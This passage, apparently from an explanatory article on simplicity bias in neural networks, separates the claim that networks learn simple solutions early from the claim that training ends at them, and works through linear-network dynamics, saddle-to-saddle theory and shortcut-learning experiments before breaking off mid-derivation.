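# Learned first or preferred at the end of training: two meanings of simplicity bias in neural networks

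## What are the two claims, and how can they come apart?

Neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples, and usually many rules would reproduce the same examples. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to favour the simple ones. Researchers cite it to explain why networks with far more adjustable numbers than training examples still work on new data. They also cite it to explain some failures, since the simplest rule in a dataset may be an accident of how someone collected it. The phrase can mean either that a network learns simple solutions earlier in training than complex ones, or that training ends at a simple solution when several would fit the data.

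### What happens in training

The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters. Together, written $\theta$, they determine the output $f_\theta(x)$ that the network gives for an input $x$. The training loss measures how badly these outputs match the correct labels $y_i$ of the $n$ training examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Most training programs estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). An epoch is one pass through the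 training set.

The network changes throughout training, and "the model" is the version somebody saved at a particular moment. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe models as snapshots of a process that unfolds in time. A snapshot is called a checkpoint, and researchers can use a series of checkpoints to test what the network was doing at step 1,000 or step 100,000.

A network reaches interpolation when it fits every training example, and convergence when further training no longer changes what it computes. Convergence can come much later, because a classifier that already gets every example right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which keeps its parameters moving. In practice, many training runs stop before convergence.

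The weight norm, $\|\theta\|$, is the overall size of the parameters, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay is a term in training that steadily shrinks the parameters. In plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to minimising $L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ instead of the loss $L(\theta)$ alone, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shrinking. If two networks have the same loss, the one with the smaller weight norm has the lower sum.

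### Two claims and two tests

The order claim is that a network learns simple solutions earlier in training than complex ones. Testing it requires a series of checkpoints and a way to tell which solution the network is using at each. Two solutions can give the same answers on the training examples, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them. A conflict test uses examples on which the candidate solutions give different answers. Running this test on every checkpoint shows when each solution first appears, and the order claim predicts that the simple one will appear earlier.

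A common conflict test in computer vision shows a network the shape of one class filled with the texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) examines the standard set of 1,280 such images and finds that some separate the two cues imperfectly. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, use a related test, in which they shuffle one feature across examples so that it no longer carries information about the label. If accuracy falls to chance, the network was relying on that feature alone.

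Finding a feature inside a network does not show that the network's output depends on it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, could decode an easy feature of the input from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

The endpoint claim is that, among solutions that fit the training data equally well, training ends at a simple one. The history of the run is irrelevant, so one runs the conflict test only once, after training has settled. Unlike the order claim, the endpoint claim requires that at least two solutions fit the data and that the network can represent both. If only one solution fits, arriving at it shows no preference.

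The endpoint claim can be proved in a small case, linear regression with many more parameters than examples, which Theodosis works through in the lecture notes *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*. The model predicts $\langle w, x\rangle$, and infinitely many vectors $w$ fit the data perfectly. Each step of SGD adds some multiple of a training input $x_i$ to $w$, so if $w$ starts at zero, it always stays in the space that the training inputs span. The only perfect fit in that space is also the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Training therefore ends at the simplest solution, if "simple" means small weight norm. The argument does not involve the order in which the model learned anything.

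Either claim can be true of a training run without the other, because they concern different points in training. The table covers cases where both the simple and the complex solution fit every training example.

| Simple first? | Simple last? | Course of the run | Order claim | Endpoint claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network finds the simple solution and keeps it | Holds | Holds |
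| Yes | No | A complex solution replaces the simple one | Holds | Fails |
| No | Yes | A simple solution replaces a complex one | Fails | Holds |
| No | No | The network finds a complex solution and keeps it | Fails | Fails |

The third row fairly describes many cases of grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data. The network first memorises the examples and only later learns a compact rule.

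The literature often uses one name for both claims. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, write that networks learn "solutions of increasing complexity over time, a phenomenon known as simplicity bias", which is the order claim. Shah and colleagues use the same term for the tendency of standard training "to find simple models", which concerns the trained network. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) switches from one meaning to the other within a single passage. The two meanings are easy to confuse because sometimes both claims are true. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, prove that a certain small network is a linear classifier both early in training and at convergence when it starts from small weights and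 trains on symmetric data that a linear boundary can separate.

Some authors treat the two claims separately. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) reviews earlier work under two headings, one for the features that networks come to rely on and one for training dynamics. Theodosis likewise lists a bias towards simple classifiers and the timing of learning as separate points.

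*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses the term in a third sense, for a preference that exists even before training, when random parameters produce simple functions much more often than complex ones. This initial bias alone establishes neither claim. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that training may preserve, distort or erase it.

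### A colour shortcut and a shape rule

Suppose a network must sort pictures into circles and squares, and in the training set most circles are red and most squares are green. Colour is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not in general. Shape is the intended rule, which stays correct when the colours change. Colour is also simpler than shape by most measures, because one pixel inside the figure is enough to identify it.

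Suppose a network trains on 1,000 pictures, and colour matches the label in 900 of them. A network that uses only colour gets the other 100 wrong. The lowest average loss it can reach is about 0.33 (with the usual logarithmic loss), which it gets by giving its answer 90% probability every time. The 100 exceptions account for roughly 70% of that loss. A network that uses shape can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Even a slight sensitivity to shape lowers the loss, so gradient descent pushes the network to rely on shape more. Shah and colleagues give a more natural example, in which colour separates white swans from bears very well, except for polar bears.

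Now suppose colour matches the label in all 1,000 examples. A colour-only network makes no mistakes, and it can bring its loss as close to zero as one likes by growing more confident. A shape-only network could do the same. Colour leaves no errors for shape to correct, so the data do not favour either rule. Only a conflict test, such as a green circle, would show which rule the network has adopted.

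An early solution can therefore disappear for two reasons. It may fail on some of the training data, as colour does at 90%, in which case minimising the loss removes it. Or it may fit all the training data and still be replaced, because something in the training procedure favours another solution that fits equally well. Only the second kind of replacement tests the endpoint claim, which compares only solutions that fit the training data. A network that moves from colour to shape at 90% does not test the claim, because colour did not fit.

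The regression model above shows how training can replace a solution that already fits all the training data. If $w$ starts far from zero, part of it will lie outside the space that the training inputs span. That part doesn't affect the training predictions, so minimizing the loss alone leaves it unchanged, and the model ends with a perfect fit but a needlessly large norm. Adding a little weight decay gradually shrinks that part away, which hardly changes the predictions on the training set but can greatly change those on new inputs.

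*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that a network favoured a low-level cue over a high-level one when both were equally present. When the experimenters planted false patterns in the low-level cue, the network began to use the high-level cue as well. Since the low-level cue no longer fitted the data by then, the second result is not evidence against the preference found in the first.

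Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) deliberately built the 100% case in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* In their synthetic training images, colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the trained networks on the combinations missing from training. All three architectures almost always classified by colour, and in two of them, accuracy when scored by any other cue was 33.3%, which is chance for three classes. They also trained networks on every combination of cues, labelled by one of the neglected cues. Those networks fit the original training set too, so solutions based on other cues existed, but ordinary training did not produce them.

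Some such preference is needed because fit to the data does not by itself determine which solution training returns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many distinct solutions that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind, and argues that a pipeline sensitive only to that performance will return an arbitrary one. The choice of colour does not look arbitrary, because the ranking of cues barely changed when Scimeca and colleagues repeated their runs from ten random starting points. The results were less clear on photographs of faces, where none of the three labelled cues (age, gender and ethnicity) accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on combinations seen in training. The networks were therefore probably using something that nobody had labelled, which a conflict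 test cannot identify because it covers only the solutions that the tester thought to include.

In the 90% case, a network could fit all 1,000 pictures by using shape, or by using colour and memorising the 100 exceptions. Which of these solutions training ends at is again an endpoint question. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, which minimises the length of the rule plus the length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained. In the example, colour leaves about 0.47 bits unexplained per picture, or 470 bits for 1,000 pictures. If the shape rule took 2,000 bits more to write down than the colour rule, colour would give the shorter total at 1,000 pictures and shape at 10,000. If colour were a perfect shortcut, it would leave nothing unexplained and would give the shorter total however large the dataset. On a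 partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that real networks moved between features along the same path as ideal compressors.

### What counts as simple

Description length, used in that last argument, is one of several measures of simplicity. Another is frequency, by which a function is simple if its output varies slowly as the input changes. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) cites a good deal of work in which networks learn the low frequencies first. Zhang, Saxe and Latham count the units that a solution needs, such as neurons or attention heads. Their theory describes saddle-to-saddle dynamics, where training passes near a series of points where the gradient is almost zero. Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces in the boundary between classes. Weight norm is another measure, and the easiest to compute.

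Biderman and colleagues compare a bias towards learning low frequencies first with a bias towards learning simple statistics of the data first, such as class averages. They note that neither bias is a straightforward generalisation of the other.

At the end of training, a solution can be the simplest by one measure but not by another. Lyu and colleagues work with the margin, the smallest score by which a network gets any training example right. In their setting, finding the largest margin for a given weight norm is equivalent to finding the smallest weight norm for a given margin. They show that adding three points to a linearly separable dataset can lead training to a linear classifier whose margin is not the largest available. That classifier is the simplest possible solution if simplicity means having the fewest straight pieces, but not if it means having the smallest weight norm for a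 given margin.

Larger networks show a similar split. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the polynomial degree needed to describe a network's output along straight lines between pairs of data points. Across 27 training configurations of one image classifier, this effective degree rose and weight norm fell as the gap between training and test accuracy grew. If simple solutions generalise better, at most one of these two measures was tracking simplicity in those networks.

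So researchers should choose the measure of simplicity before looking at the result. Otherwise they can call whatever training ends at "simple", and the endpoint claim cannot fail. The order claim has a similar problem if "simple" means quick to learn, because it is then almost true by definition that networks learn simple things first. The 2019 experiment on low-level and high-level cues measured complexity this way, by counting how many epochs a network needed to learn each cue.

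### When training ends

"The end of training" may mean interpolation, convergence or whichever checkpoint someone chose to keep. Das and colleagues recorded the epoch at which training accuracy reached 99.5%, which is nearly interpolation, separately from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They trained versions of a small image classifier that differed in the overall scale of their random starting weights. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every version passed 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the starting scale. Fitting the training set therefore did not determine which solution the network learned.

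Extending the runs to 5,000 epochs left the spread essentially unchanged, but a larger learning rate combined with a penalty on weight norm cut it to 0.3 percentage points. This matters for any test of the endpoint claim, because in practice researchers observe only a long period in which little seems to change, not convergence itself. A network that has barely changed for thousands of epochs under one training setup may reach a different solution under a slightly different setup.

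People may also keep a checkpoint from before interpolation. In the same experiments, networks trained with Adam and related optimisers on batches of 64 images or fewer reached their lowest validation loss before they had fitted the training set. The endpoint claim compares solutions that fit the data equally well, but a network saved at that point does not yet fit all of it.

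## Why do networks often learn simple solutions first?

For some small networks, we can solve the equations of training exactly and see when the network learns each part of its task. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) did this for linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Their solution gives the simplest mechanism behind the claim that networks often learn simple solutions first.

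### Two patterns in a linear network

A two-layer linear network computes $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. A single matrix could represent every function this network can, but the extra layer changes how the network learns.

The task of such a network breaks up into patterns. Each pattern pairs a direction in the inputs with a direction in the outputs, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two vary together across the training set. The patterns are the singular vectors of the input-output correlation matrix, and the strengths are its singular values. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) describes a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One pattern separates the animals, which can move, from the plants, which have roots. Weaker patterns separate the canary from the salmon and the oak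 from the rose.

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and each pattern starts with its own route through the hidden layer. The patterns then do not interact, and each comes down to two weights, $u$ into the hidden layer and $v$ out of it. The strength learned so far is $a = uv$, and the pattern contributes $\frac{1}{2}(s-a)^2$ to the loss. With very small steps, gradient descent follows

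$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(s - uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(s - uv)$$

If the two weights start equal ("balanced"), they stay equal, and the product rule gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (u^2 + v^2)(s - a) = 2a\,(s - a)$$

The factor $s - a$ is the error that remains. The factor $a$ means that a pattern grows in proportion to how much of it the network already has. From a tiny starting value $a_0$, growth is exponential at rate $2s$ and levels off as $a$ approaches $s$. The pattern reaches half its strength at

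$$t_{1/2} \approx \frac{\ln(s/a_0)}{2s}$$

With $a_0 = 0.000001$, a pattern of strength 3 takes about 2.5 units of time and a pattern of strength 1 takes about 6.9. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is roughly 2,500 and 6,900 steps. The two hardly overlap, since the weak pattern has grown only to 0.0007 when the strong one reaches 99% of its target, at $t = 3.3$. The total loss drops from 5 to 0.5, barely changes until about $t = 4.6$, then drops to zero. The flat stretch between the two drops is called a plateau.

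At $t = 4$, the network would have learned only the strong pattern. But it eventually learns both patterns fully, so the order is not evidence of a final preference. With these inputs, only one linear map reaches zero loss, so this case does not test the claim that networks prefer simple solutions at the end of training.

The one exception is a hidden layer with fewer units than there are patterns. Saxe and colleagues show that training then ends with only the strongest patterns, because the layer can't hold the rest.

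A network with no hidden layer, trained on the same data, ends at the same map but learns every pattern at about the same time. It follows $da/dt = s - a$, so starting from zero, it has learned half of each pattern at $t = 0.69$, regardless of the pattern's strength $s$. The order in the two-layer network therefore comes from multiplying one weight by another.

Learning in this order can also cause temporary mistakes. In the canary and salmon example, Saxe and colleagues found that the strength of the network's prediction that a salmon can fly first rises and then falls. While the network has learned only the broader patterns, it predicts that part of what is true of the canary is also true of the salmon. They proved that a network without a hidden layer never makes this kind of error.

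The assumption that each pattern starts with its own route is artificial, but in simulations that started from small random weights, the learning curves still came close to the formula. The curves of a network with tanh units, which squash their output into a fixed range, also came close, though according to the 2013 paper this agreement probably depends on the task.

### Wide networks that behave like narrow ones

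Zhang and colleagues extend this picture to networks that are not linear. They consider a layer with $H$ units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \phi(x; u_i)\, v_i$$

where $u_i$ are the weights inside unit $i$ and $v_i$ are its outgoing weights. A unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head (a component that mixes information between positions in a text). The smallest number of units that could express a solution, their measure of its complexity, is its effective width.

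This measure depends on the architecture. In a linear network, it counts patterns. In a network of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, it counts the kinks in the function. It may not match what a person would call simple. By this measure, colour is simpler than shape only if the network needs fewer units for colour.

The theory starts from the fact that every resting point of a narrow network, where the gradient is zero, reappears in every wider network of the same type. For example, when a network with a single unit is trained until its loss can fall no further, it is at a resting point. Adding a copy of that unit and dividing the outgoing weight between the two leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is still zero, because each copy's gradient is a multiple of the original unit's. Giving the new unit zero weights instead usually has the same effect.

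In the wider network, however, this point is usually not the best available, because the spare unit could lower the loss by doing something different. The point is now a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in at least one direction. Near a saddle the gradient is tiny, so training slows down and the loss plateaus.

Invariant manifolds help explain the routes training takes between saddles. An invariant manifold is a set of weights that training never leaves once it is inside. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical throughout training. In many architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero. If all 50 units of a network are copies of one another, the network behaves like a network with one unit throughout training. A network also behaves like a smaller one if its ReLU units have weights proportional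 to each other, or if one linear unit's weights are a combination of the others'.

Suppose a network is at a saddle with one effective unit, and a small nudge makes one group of units differ from the rest while leaving each group uniform. The network then behaves like one with two units until it settles at a solution for two units. If two units cannot fit the data, that solution is normally another saddle and the process can repeat, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

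Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddles and the manifolds exist for any training data, in both shallow and deep networks. A sequence of increasingly complex solutions therefore exists, but the proofs don't establish that training follows it, because an arbitrary nudge would make all 50 units different at once.

The loss is above zero at each intermediate step, so moving past one does not test whether training prefers simple solutions at the end. Learning stops once the network fits all the training data exactly, because the gradient is then zero, though some two-layer ReLU networks stop earlier, at a simple solution that does not fit the data. Zhang and colleagues call the simplicity bias they study "dynamical" and distinguish it from a "stationary" bias that does not depend on the course of training.

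### Why units join a few at a time

Training stays close to the staircase only if one part of the network grows much faster than the rest each time training leaves a saddle. Zhang and colleagues find that the data can cause this uneven growth in some architectures and the initial weights can cause it in others.

Linear networks learn simple solutions first because of the data. While the weights are near zero, those of every unit grow exponentially along each pattern in the data, at a rate set by the pattern's strength. If the weights start at around $\epsilon$, then by the time those for the strongest pattern (strength $s_1$) are of order 1, those for the next (strength $s_2$) have reached only about $\epsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and strengths of 3 and 1, that is about 0.01. All the units' weights then point in nearly the same direction, so the network acts as if it had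 one unit. This agrees with the earlier two-pattern calculation, but it shows how random starting weights become aligned instead of assuming that they are.

Exponential growth preserves the ratios between units. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first will always be 25% larger, and neither breaks away. In other architectures the growth is quadratic, because two weights inside the same unit multiply each other. One example is a simplified attention head that lacks the usual softmax step. The simplest equation of this kind is $dv/dt = v^2$, with the solution

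$$v(t) = \frac{1}{1/v(0) - t}$$

A unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at $t = 99$, when a unit that started at 0.008 has reached only 0.04. The ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to 26, so nearly all of the network's output comes from one unit while the others are still close to zero. Here the stages come from chance differences in the initial weights, and they would appear even if no pattern in the data were stronger than the others.

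The two mechanisms give different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations.

| | Linear network | Simplified attention |
|---|---|---|
| What separates the stages | Differences between pattern strengths | Differences between the units' initial weights |
| Weights during a plateau | All units share a few directions | A few units are large and the rest near zero |
| Effect of adding units | Hardly any | Shorter plateaus |
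| Effect of making all patterns equally strong | Only the first plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but they remain |

Adding units to an attention model shortens its training plateaus. With more units, the largest random starting values tend to be closer together, so the leading unit starts less far ahead of the others.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The middle plateau lasted longer for harder pairs. In the linear network, the strength that governs this plateau is 1.38 for 3 and 5, compared with 3.90 for the easier pair, 0 and 1. Although the hidden layer had 1,000 units, its weights never spanned more than about two directions, and each sudden fall in the loss coincided with growth along one of them. The initial weights were extremely small, around 0.000001, which makes this a favourable case for the theory.

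### When the stages disappear

Making the patterns equally strong removes the intermediate stages only in linear networks. Large random initial weights remove them in both architectures, because the network then starts far from any manifold on which it would act like a narrow one. In the two-pattern calculation, if $a_0$ is 0.1, the weak pattern is already 61% learned when the strong one reaches 99%, and no plateau separates them. At intermediate weight scales the plateaus are less distinct, but Zhang and colleagues found that the network still learned solutions in roughly increasing order of complexity.

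The arrangement of the initial weights matters as well as their size. In another simulation, a linear network started with large weights that all lay along a few directions, plus a small random disturbance. Its loss fell quickly at first, with no initial plateau, and then passed through the usual stages.

Tanh units disrupt the process for a different reason. Tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so a tanh network begins like a linear one, with all its units aligned. But as the weights grow and the units begin to behave nonlinearly, proportional units no longer stay proportional. The network drifts off the manifold, and the theory can no longer predict its behavior. Intermediate stages are also absent when a single unit can express every solution, as in a linear network with only one output.

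Networks can learn in a particular order even without saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work on networks whose weights barely move from their initial values. The loss of these networks falls smoothly, without plateaus near saddles, yet they still learn some components of the target function faster than others.

The theory is best supported near the start of training. The growth-rate results cover two-layer networks with weights close to zero, in the linear and quadratic cases. For later stages, Zhang and colleagues argue by analogy that the same thing happens around each new saddle. They conjecture that the linear mechanism extends to ReLU networks and the quadratic one to higher powers, and that the same distinction predicts how deep networks behave. Their simulations of several three-layer networks do show stages.

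According to their review, researchers have proved what happens throughout training from vanishingly small weights only for diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own separate chain of weights. For other linear networks, such proofs require the special starting weights used in the two-pattern calculation. Without those weights, only the approach to the first saddle is well understood.

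In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) take the theory a little further in deep networks. They study networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the overall size of the weights, near saddles where some neurons have zero weights. They prove that a network that starts close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while the small weights settle on a direction without growing much. In their experiments, the network then escaped and approached another saddle, but they could not prove that it must. They describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics over all of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

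### Image classifiers and language models

Practical networks are much larger than the ones in these proofs and rarely start from such small weights, so counting their effective units would be hard. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* instead measures the complexity of the data statistics a network has used. The simplest statistic of a class of images is their average. The covariance is the next simplest, and describes how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

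The experimenters made imitations of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the crudest imitation, the images in each class were random noise with the same average and covariance as the real images in that class, and no other structure. Image-generating networks produced two better imitations, which captured more of the higher-order structure. The experimenters then trained the same image classifier on each collection, always from the same initial weights, and measured its accuracy on real photographs.

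For about the first 50 steps, a network trained only on structured noise was as accurate on real photographs as one trained on the photographs themselves. Training on real images had therefore not yet raised accuracy beyond what a network could reach from averages and covariances alone. With the two better imitations, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps, which is hard to explain unless the network was coming to depend on finer structure. Equal accuracy alone does not prove that two networks compute the same thing, since each might be right about different pictures.

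The same order appeared in a two-layer network, three kinds of convolutional network and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A pretrained network learns faster and starts with large, strongly correlated weights. Networks can therefore learn in this order without starting from small random weights, though such weights are central to most of the theory above.

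Whether a network's solution becomes more complex during training can depend on how complexity is measured. Experimenters trained a single artificial neuron to separate two classes of points. It first used only the difference between the class averages, then corrected for the covariance, and finally took higher-order statistics into account. The statistics it used became more complex, but the boundary it drew between the classes was always a straight line, so its function did not become more complex, whether one counts units or straight pieces. The paper conjectures that the general claim holds for any model that learns to classify by SGD.

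Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, extended the idea to text. They replaced pixel statistics with interactions between words (strictly, tokens, which are words or parts of words). An interaction of order three is a dependence among three words that dependences between pairs cannot reproduce. To imitate a text collection, they built a special transformer whose depth limits the order of the interactions it can learn. With two, four and six layers, the limits are 3, 9 and 33. They had these models rewrite real texts word by word.

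This time the experimenters trained an ordinary transformer on the real text and tested it on the imitations as it learned. The main experiment used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and a BERT-type model, which learns to fill in missing words. Until about step 6,000, the model's loss was nearly the same on every imitation. It showed no noticeable improvement after about 10,000 steps on the imitation limited to order 3, or after about 30,000 steps on the one limited to order 9. It was still improving on the imitation that went up to order 33 when training ended at 100,000 steps.

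Rende and colleagues found the same order in a small GPT-style model, which predicts the next word. Its loss on the low-order imitations stopped improving within 500 steps, while its loss on the others kept falling. The overall loss fell smoothly, so a model can learn in order of complexity without visible plateaus. The method's main weakness is that the imitations were made by rewriting real stories, so some of the original higher-order structure may have survived in texts that were supposed to lack it.

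Other evidence from language models is consistent with this. Biderman and colleagues review work in which a model's predictions first correlate with the frequencies of single words, then with those of word pairs, and then with those of triples, across model sizes and architectures. They also discuss OpenFold, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and seems to learn one spatial dimension after another. Structures from early checkpoints were close to the best possible flattened versions of the final prediction. That resembles a linear network learning its strongest pattern first, since the best flattened version keeps the directions in which the structure extends furthest. But Biderman and colleagues leave open which theory of simplicity bias, if any, explains this behavior.

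### Simple patterns or common ones?

Biderman and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that networks may just learn patterns in order of how often they occur, and that simple patterns happen to occur more often, either in nature or because of how people collect data. This would change the meaning of most of these results.

The theory of linear networks gives the objection some support. In that theory, a pattern's strength reflects how much of the training set it explains, not how simple it is, and depends partly on how common the pattern is. Each pattern needs just one unit, so all are equally simple by the measure of Zhang and colleagues, and strength alone determines which one the network learns first. Saxe and colleagues found that in data with a tree-like structure, networks learn broad distinctions, such as animal against plant, before fine ones because the broad ones are stronger.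 When they altered the similarities between items to make distinctions lower down the tree stronger, those distinctions gained the advantage in learning.

Learning in stages is harder to explain by differences in pattern strength when the model uses simplified attention. When Zhang and colleagues made all the patterns equally strong, their models still learned a solution with one head before a solution with two, so those differences cannot have caused that order.

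Watching a model learn from ordinary text is not enough to tell whether it learns some patterns first because they are simpler or because they are more common. A three-word phrase can never occur more often than the word pairs inside it, and a pair can never occur more often than its words, so low-order statistics are both simpler and more common. The TinyStories experiments have the same limitation because the model trained on natural stories.

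To tell the explanations apart, an experiment would have to vary how common a rule is without changing how complex it is. Suppose each training example is a string of random bits, and the first bit shows which of two rules gives the label. Under the simple rule, the label is the second bit. Under the complex rule, it depends on whether the number of ones among the next three bits is odd or even. If each rule governed half the examples, the patterns would still differ in frequency, because three bits have eight possible settings and one bit has only two. If the complex rule instead governs 80% of the examples, each setting of the three bits occurs under that rule in 10% of the training set, and each value of the single bit occurs under the simple rule in 10% as well.

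If the network still learned the simple rule first, the rule's frequency could not be the reason, especially since the complex rule would remove four times as much of the loss. If it learned the complex rule first, the experimenter could lower that rule's 80% share until the order reversed. Repeating this with rules of different complexity would show how much more common a complex rule has to be for a network to learn it as early as a simple one. If only frequency mattered, that amount would be the same however complex the rules were.

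Whether simplicity or frequency sets the order of learning would affect when a network picks up shortcuts. If simplicity does, the network should learn a simple shortcut early, even when it applies to a small part of the data. If frequency does, the network should learn a rare shortcut late, however simple it is, and could first learn a complicated pattern that appears thousands of times.

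## When does the simple solution learned first remain the final one?

In 2020, Shah and colleagues built datasets in which a simple feature and a complex feature each predict the label perfectly. Networks trained on these datasets used only the simple feature. Researchers often cite this result as evidence that simplicity lasts to the end of training.

### Two features that both work

Each point in the synthetic datasets has 50 coordinates and belongs to one of two classes. In one dataset, the classes lie on opposite sides of zero along the first coordinate, so a single cut separates them. Along each of the other 49 coordinates, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. An image dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, follows the same plan by stacking a handwritten digit on a small photograph. One class pairs the digit 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other pairs the digit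 1 with a photograph of a truck.

After training, Shah and colleagues applied the shuffling test described earlier to one set of features at a time. They measured performance by AUC, which is 1 when a network's scores separate the classes perfectly and about 0.5 when they are no better than chance. Shuffling the simple coordinate lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.5. Shuffling all the banded coordinates at once left it at 1.0 and barely changed the network's scores. The same thing happened with 249 banded coordinates and one simple one. On three versions of MNIST-CIFAR, four standard image classifiers had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54 with the digits shuffled and 1.00 with the photographs shuffled.

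The banded coordinates were not too hard to learn, since the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy without the simple coordinate, from the same number of examples. The photographs were a slightly weaker alternative to the digits, as one of the image classifiers reached 95.4% accuracy on them alone. The synthetic data therefore give the cleaner comparison. On these data, changing the optimiser, the activation function or the scale of the initial weights, or penalising weight norm, made no difference.

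This design tests the endpoint claim, because both solutions fit the data and the networks can represent both. Shah and colleagues ran the shuffling test only on trained networks, not on a series of checkpoints, so it does not test the order claim. They stopped training when the training loss fell below 0.01 or after 500 epochs, whichever came first. By then the networks had fitted the data but had not necessarily converged.

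A theorem in the same paper covers early training in a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs have one simple coordinate, one with three bands and many that are pure noise. After a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the problem, the weights on the simple coordinate are much larger than those on the three-band coordinate, which have hardly moved from their random starting values.

The banded coordinates were bound to be slow to learn. Image classifiers use averages and covariances first, as the previous section described, and these statistics don't distinguish the classes on the banded coordinates. Shah and colleagues arranged the five and seven bands so that both classes have the same variance, and because the bands are symmetric, the classes also have the same average.

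If training favoured the simple solution regardless of the starting point, a network that started with the complex solution should switch. Shah and colleagues trained a network to rely on seven-band coordinates, then mixed its weights with random ones in different proportions and trained each mixture on data that also contained a simple coordinate. When at least half of the mixture was random, the network ended up using only the simple coordinate. With a smaller random share, it still relied on the seven-band coordinates, though much less than before. Even the unmixed network began to use the simple coordinate as well, which they suggest may be because its training loss was not yet zero.

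These results show a pull towards the simple feature, but the starting point still affected where training ended. They are also weaker evidence for the endpoint claim than they may seem, because adding random weights lowered the network's initial accuracy. Training therefore did not move the heavily mixed networks away from a solution that already worked.

Chance also affects which feature a network relies on when none is simpler than the rest. On data where every coordinate had five bands, networks with different random starting weights came to rely on different coordinates.

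### A simple feature that is sometimes wrong

In another experiment, the simple coordinate carried no information for 10% of the examples. Guessing gets half of those right, so this coordinate alone could predict the label with 95% accuracy. The other 49 coordinates had seven bands each and predicted the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues trained networks of six sizes on 40,000 examples, with up to 10 million updates per run. For each size, they tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the network that did best on validation data.

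The selected networks still relied on the simple coordinate. They reached 98% to nearly 100% accuracy on the training set but only about 95% on new data, and shuffling the simple coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. They had memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the bands, like the network in the earlier picture example that uses colour and memorises the 100 exceptions.

Stronger weight decay prevented the memorisation, but it did not make the networks learn the bands. Accuracy stayed at 95% on both the training and test data, even after 10 million updates, although a perfect solution existed. Training can therefore keep a simple early solution even when it makes errors and a better one exists. Shah and colleagues note that other settings or variants of SGD might still find a perfect solution.

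### Why a fitted example has little further effect

When the simple feature is always right, the loss function itself helps to explain why the complex feature stays unused. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and let the margin of an example be $m = y f_\theta(x)$, which is positive when the network classifies it correctly. The logistic loss, and the direction in which the example pushes the parameters, are

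$$\ell(m) = \ln(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\; y\, \frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}$$

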